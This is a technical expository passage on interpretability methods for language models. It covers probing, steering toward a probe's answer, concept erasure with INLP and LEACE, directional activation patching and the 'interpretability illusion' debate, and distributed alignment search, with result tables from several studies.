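A probe can recover Ben's current number from a part of the hidden state that the later layers never read. Suppose a hidden state has two components, *a* and *b*, which are both +1 when the number is 91 and −1 when it is 52, and the later layers read only *b*. A probe on *a* is always right, but changing *a* never changes the model's answer. Because *a* and *b* agree in every text, no probe can show which one the later layers read, so a researcher has to intervene on the hidden state to find out.

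| Intervention | What the researcher changes | What they measure | What success shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Adds a direction to the hidden state | How often the answer moves to the intended value | Later layers respond to that direction | The push can force an answer by a route the model doesn't normally use |
| Removal | Deletes whatever a linear probe could use to predict a property | How far the model's accuracy falls | Later layers needed something in the deleted part | Related features may disappear too, and nonlinear copies may remain |
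| Replacement | Copies part of the hidden state from another run | How often the answer changes to match the other run | The copied part can carry the value | The copy can activate a normally silent route |

### Steering toward the probe's answer

Ravulapalli and colleagues used their probe's output to correct binding errors. In this experiment, each prompt listed six entity-obligation pairs, followed by 256 tokens of code-like filler. For each obligation *c*, they computed μ(c), the average hidden state at the query position over training trials where *c* was the right answer. If the model was about to answer *e* and the probe returned *p*, they replaced the hidden state h with

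h + α‖h‖ · (μ(p) − μ(e)) / ‖μ(p) − μ(e)‖

and ran the remaining layers. With α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as h itself. The method needs no right answers at test time, and it changes nothing when the probe and the model agree.

Accuracy rose on all eight models, by an average of 0.168 (95 percent interval 0.066 to 0.280). For comparison, the researchers also pushed in a random direction and toward the right obligation:

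| Model | Accuracy before and after | Errors corrected, probe's target | Errors corrected, right target | Errors corrected, random direction | Correct answers kept, probe's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.323 → 0.752 | 67% | 94% | 8% | 93% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.487 → 0.760 | 63% | 96% | 3% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 → 0.472 | 29% | 54% | 6% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.320 → 0.415 | 31% | 94% | 5% | 64% |
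| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.247 → 0.287 | 10% | 18% | 2% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.890 → 0.897 | 52% | 100% | 18% | 94% |

The probe's mistakes limited the gain on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the right target corrected three times as many errors as the probe's target did. On DeepSeek-Coder, even the right target rarely corrected an error, so a better probe would not have helped much. When the probe misread a trial, the push could also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. On Qwen2.5-14B, this damage almost canceled the benefit.

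The researchers also added the difference between the output vectors of the right and wrong answers at the final layer, which corrected 99 to 100 percent of errors. Apart from a rescaling step, each logit is the dot product of the final hidden state with a token's output vector, so adding β(e₉₁ − e₅₂) raises the logit of 91 relative to that of 52 by β‖e₉₁ − e₅₂‖². This would happen even in a network with random weights that stored nothing about Ben. The researchers used this comparison only to check their code, but it shows that a direction can force an answer without being one the model uses to find it.

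The same problem may affect earlier layers. The model is about to answer 91 on many of the trials that go into μ(91), so the average may reflect preparation to output that number as well as Ben's binding. A researcher could separate the two by asking the model whether Ben's number is above 60. A push that changes the stored number from 52 to 91 should change the answer from "no" to "yes," while a push that only makes the model more likely to output "91" should not.

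The method also transferred poorly. In a second implementation with a fixed layer and strength, pushing toward the probe's answer corrected 24.5 to 59.3 percent of errors on four Pythia models, but at most 18.9 percent on four small models from other families. On those four, even pushing toward the right target corrected only 13.0 to 37.8 percent. The researchers also found that later layers were no less sensitive to the binding direction when the model made an error.

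They also tried inserting the probe's answer into the prompt, which raised accuracy by an average of 0.205 across six models. DeepSeek-Coder gained the most, going from 0.279 to 0.687. This is hard to reconcile with their main probing experiment, where the probe was right on only 13.8 percent of that model's errors, so correcting all of those would have raised accuracy to only about 0.37. Either the probes differed greatly between the two experiments or the inserted text helped in some other way.

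### Steering at different points in training

Ravulapalli and Chadha repeated the steering on checkpoints of two Pythia models:

| Model and training step | Errors | Corrected with the right target | Corrected with the probe's target | Corrected with a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Pythia-1.4B, 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| Pythia-1.4B, 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |
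| Pythia-6.9B, 1,000 | 221 | 29 | 18 | 5 |
| Pythia-6.9B, 8,000 | 214 | 98 | 35 | 7 |
| Pythia-6.9B, 143,000 | 182 | 159 | 100 | 15 |

The two targeted pushes are identical when the probe's target is right, so any difference between their results must come from errors on which that target was wrong. For Pythia-1.4B at step 8,000, the difference is 183 of 298 errors, so the probe's target was wrong on at least 61 percent of them. By the end of training, this minimum had fallen to 25 percent. At step 8,000, steering toward the probe's answer lowered accuracy over all trials from 0.255 to 0.238, because it spoiled more correct answers than it fixed wrong ones.

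Between steps 1,000 and 8,000, Pythia-1.4B became far easier to steer toward the right answer, but the binding did not become easier to read. In the separate probing trials described earlier, the probe was right on about 23 percent of errors at both steps. Perhaps by step 8,000 the model had learned a usable direction for outputting each obligation but still represented poorly which obligation went with which entity. Nadaf's function vectors also often steered models to answers that no decoder could read, so steering doesn't require a readable answer.

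### Removing what a probe can find

If the model needs a piece of information, deleting it should make the model's answers worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this on BERT in *Amnesic Probing*, using iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, removed the probe's directions from every hidden state, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until a probe did hardly better than always giving the most common label, then measured how well BERT could still predict words.

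BERT could see the words it had to predict and originally got about 94 percent right:

| Property | Probe's accuracy | Directions removed | BERT's accuracy afterward | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
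| Type of name, such as person or place | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe could read where phrases start, but deleting this information didn't hurt BERT's predictions, so its output layer apparently doesn't depend on it. When BERT had to predict masked words instead, the deletion lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7 to 56.9 percent, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5 percent. The result for grammatical relations is much harder to interpret, because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's hidden states leaves almost nothing, and removing random directions was nearly as harmful.

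Deleting a property can also delete others that correlate with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the deleted property's labels as extra input and retrained its output layer. Accuracy returned to at least 92 percent for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 73.8 percent, so the deletion there had removed more than intended. But retraining with the extra labels also improved an unmodified BERT by 3 to 4 points, which could hide some unintended loss in the other cases.

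*LEACE* (2023) presents a more economical way to delete a property. It proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when all classes have the same average hidden state. A linear classifier's average score for a class is its score at the class average, and with a convex loss, varying around that average can't reduce the expected loss. The smallest edit that makes the averages equal is

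r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − E[h])

where W rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in all directions, P projects onto the directions in which they vary with the label, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. For 20 locker numbers, this removes at most 19 directions.

The guarantee covers linear classifiers, but the later layers of a transformer are not linear. In the earlier XOR example, the answer depends on the product of *s* (who has which locker) and *q* (whom the question is about). The average hidden state is (0, 0) for both answers, so LEACE changes nothing. A later layer can still multiply *s* by *q* and answer correctly. If the model still answers correctly after LEACE, that doesn't show it can do without *s* and *q*.

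The information can also be linear within each kind of question. If the question is always about Ana, *q* is constant and *s* alone gives the answer. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore distinguishes equalizing the averages overall from equalizing them within each stratum of the task. It also points out that equal averages don't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5. If a score is always 0 for one class, and is −1 two-thirds of the time and 2 otherwise for the other, both averages are 0, but the first class scores higher two-thirds of the time.

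A newer method, SPLINCE, limits unintended damage by preserving the covariance between the hidden states and the main task's labels. It doesn't help when testing for Ben's current number, because that number is both the property to delete and the right answer.

Erasure at a single layer can also fail because later layers may look up the number again from earlier tokens. *LEACE* addresses this with *concept scrubbing*, which deletes the property at each layer in turn. Erasure can also depend on position. Tang and colleagues' erasure of the "removed" tag worked only at the object's name. In the role study by Dawlah and colleagues, deleting directions from a subspace with almost no readable role information still harmed one model's answers about roles.

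### Replacing one direction

Activation patching copies activations from one run into another, as Oh and Demberg did with the state at the period after a swap. Copying a whole hidden state can show where a value is available, but not which part of the vector carries it. To narrow this down, a researcher can copy only the component along one direction v of length one:

h_new = h + (v · h_source − v · h) v

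Even if the answer changes as expected, v may not be a direction that the model normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a tiny network. It converts an input *x* into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and outputs

0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x

Only the third component, h₃, carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

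If we run the network on 1 and copy from a run on 5 along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the first two components, the hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. The patch activates h₂ because h₁ differs between the two runs. Patching h₃ would change the output by the same amount, even though the direction we patched contributes nothing to the output in a normal run.

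Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which two people, such as Mary and John, go to a store and John gives something to the other, so the right completion is "Mary." They trained a direction inside a feedforward block to carry information about which name came first. Copying only the activations along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent, but copying the whole block's activations increased that preference by 8 percent. After they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the block's output, the reduction was only 13.5 percent. At least three-quarters of the dimensions inside this block have no effect on its output, so many such combinations are possible.

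A direction in the residual stream passed the same check. Copying it reduced the preference by 140.7 percent, enough to reverse the preference on average. Copying only the part that affects later computation still reduced it by 127.5 percent. The method can therefore find good directions, but a large effect from one direction is suspicious if replacing the entire component has no effect.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the check can reject good directions. In the tiny network, h₃ does carry the input. Removing the part of its direction that can't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shorter vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5. The misleading direction would give 2.6 by the same calculation, so the check would favor it over h₃.

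This objection depends on leaving the vector short. If we rescale it to length one, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 for both directions. The network has only one output, so only one direction can change it, and copying along that direction always copies the whole answer. The tiny network is therefore too simple to test the check, and the GPT-2 experiment is more informative.

Wu and colleagues are not convinced by that experiment either. The patch made GPT-2 choose the other name only 4.2 percent of the time, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Such patches succeeded about 85 percent of the time in their own work on another model. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components often share a signal, so a component is important if patching it removes nearly half of the preference, even if that alone can't reverse the answer. The low success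 rate is a good reason not to say that this direction controls the answer, but it doesn't explain why the direction had a large effect when the whole block had none.

Wu and colleagues also regard routes that carry nothing in a normal run as facts about a network rather than illusions. They may be right that such routes are worth studying, but these routes are not evidence that the model uses the value there.

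### Matching a model to an algorithm

Both groups found their directions with *distributed alignment search*, which tests whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. Suppose the algorithm first identifies Ben's latest statement and then reads the number in it. The researcher transforms the hidden state with a learned, reversible map φ and assigns some of the new coordinates to "latest statement." They replace those coordinates with the values from another run, reverse the map and let the model finish. They train φ to make the model's answers match what the algorithm would give if its "latest statement" came from the other run. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of matches on held-out examples.

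The original method allows φ only to rotate or reflect the hidden state, both linear operations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such a limit, a map exists that matches almost any algorithm to any network that solves the task. The proof mainly assumes that different inputs always produce different hidden states and that some hidden state at each layer can produce any desired output. The map can then recover the input from the hidden state, run the algorithm itself, and output a new hidden state that produces the required answer.

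The theorem shows only that such a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data. But the researchers also trained nonlinear maps on Pythia models with random weights, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. The maps matched the proposed algorithm 100 percent of the time, although the models couldn't do the task. For Pythia-410M, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training, though the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. A linear map came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model.

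Even if an intervention changes the answer, φ may have done the computation itself, just as a powerful probe can. Restricting φ to linear maps makes success more informative, but it assumes that the model stores its variables linearly. A researcher who allows nonlinear maps should at least repeat the search for φ on untrained copies of the model, as with nonlinear probes.

### Errors that a probe detects but steering does not correct

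Two studies from 2026 report that detecting errors did not make it possible to correct them. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, on 500 trivia questions. Their probes predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.73, but the model's own confidence was a better predictor on the five largest models. They then added the average difference between hidden states on right and wrong answers just before the model answered, but this corrected none of the wrong answers at any of the six strengths they tried.

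The choice of direction could explain much of this failure. A direction that separates right from wrong answers in general does not contain the answer to a particular question. If a model's correct locker answers are spread evenly over all numbers, their average favors none of them, so a push toward "right" should not favor 91. Such a push can still change general behavior, as when Yang and Jia made models retract more of their answers, including correct ones.

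Still, a result of exactly zero is odd. It stayed at zero even when the models sampled their answers at random, although resampling alone should correct a few wrong answers. Something besides the choice of direction may have prevented corrections, such as garbled output or a bug in the code.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, used 400 short medical cases, 144 of which described a hazard that needed action. Qwen2.5-7B detected 65 of the hazards, while a linear probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. They compared several ways to correct the missed hazards, including some on Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computations through a layer of labeled concepts:

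| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B, suppressing hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B, suppressing random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, setting 20 learned features linked to hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering at strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction at strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
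| Qwen, steering at strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The strongest steering helped but left 76 percent of the missed hazards uncorrected. Computing time ran out before a random direction could be tested at that strength. At strength 5, a random direction corrected three missed hazards but lost nine correct detections, a net loss of six, while steering had a net gain of ten.

The gap between what the probe could read and what the model did is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The researchers classified Qwen's written answers by keywords, and an improved keyword list raised Qwen's measured detection rate from 45 to 73 percent. The probe's score may also be inflated. Doctors wrote half of the cases, and the other half were real patient messages. Of the doctors' cases, 66 percent were hazardous, compared with only 6 percent of the patient messages. A probe that detected only which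 half a case came from would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.83. Testing the probe within each half would remove this shortcut.

These experiments differ from the binding repairs in several ways:

| | Ravulapalli and colleagues | Roy and colleagues | Basu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find a pairing stated in the prompt | Recall a fact from training | Judge a medical case |
| Answer | One token from a short list | Open-ended | Up to 300 tokens of text |
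| Direction | From the model's answer to the probe's answer on that trial | Between wrong and right answers in general | From missed to detected hazards in general |
| Site | Query position, where the probe also reads | Last token before the answer, where the probe also reads | Last token, though the probe reads an average over all input tokens |
| Size of the push | Half the length of the hidden state | Up to three standard deviations | A fixed length of up to 10 |

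The intervention site may be especially important in the medical study. A probe that averages over all tokens can detect a hazard that the model has represented only where the text mentions it. Adding a direction at the last token doesn't change those earlier states or make the model attend to them. Guo and colleagues, by contrast, corrected most of Llama's old-value errors by redirecting attention to the tokens that held the current value.

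Ravulapalli and colleagues did not test their method on trivia or medical cases, so nobody knows which difference matters most. A simple experiment would steer the model on the binding task with the difference between its average hidden states on right and wrong trials, at the same layer and strength as before. If the choice of direction matters most, this should correct few errors. The reverse experiment is harder because almost every trivia question has its own answer, which leaves too few examples per answer to compute an average hidden state.

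The binding experiments include cases that are only readable, only steerable, both, or neither. Here, steerable means that a push toward the right obligation corrects most errors. This doesn't show that the unmodified model uses that direction. The probing and steering results come from separate sets of trials.

| | Steerable | Hardly steerable |
|---|---|---|
| **Readable** | Pythia-1.4B at the end of training: the probe is right on 225 of 272 errors, and steering corrects 241 of 271 | Four small models outside the Pythia family: the probe is right on at least 47 percent of errors, but steering corrects only 13 to 38 percent |
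| **Hardly readable** | Pythia-1.4B at step 8,000: the probe is right on 74 of 321 errors, but steering corrects 239 of 298 | Pythia-1.4B at step 1,000: the probe is right on 75 of 330 errors, and steering corrects 9 of 324 |
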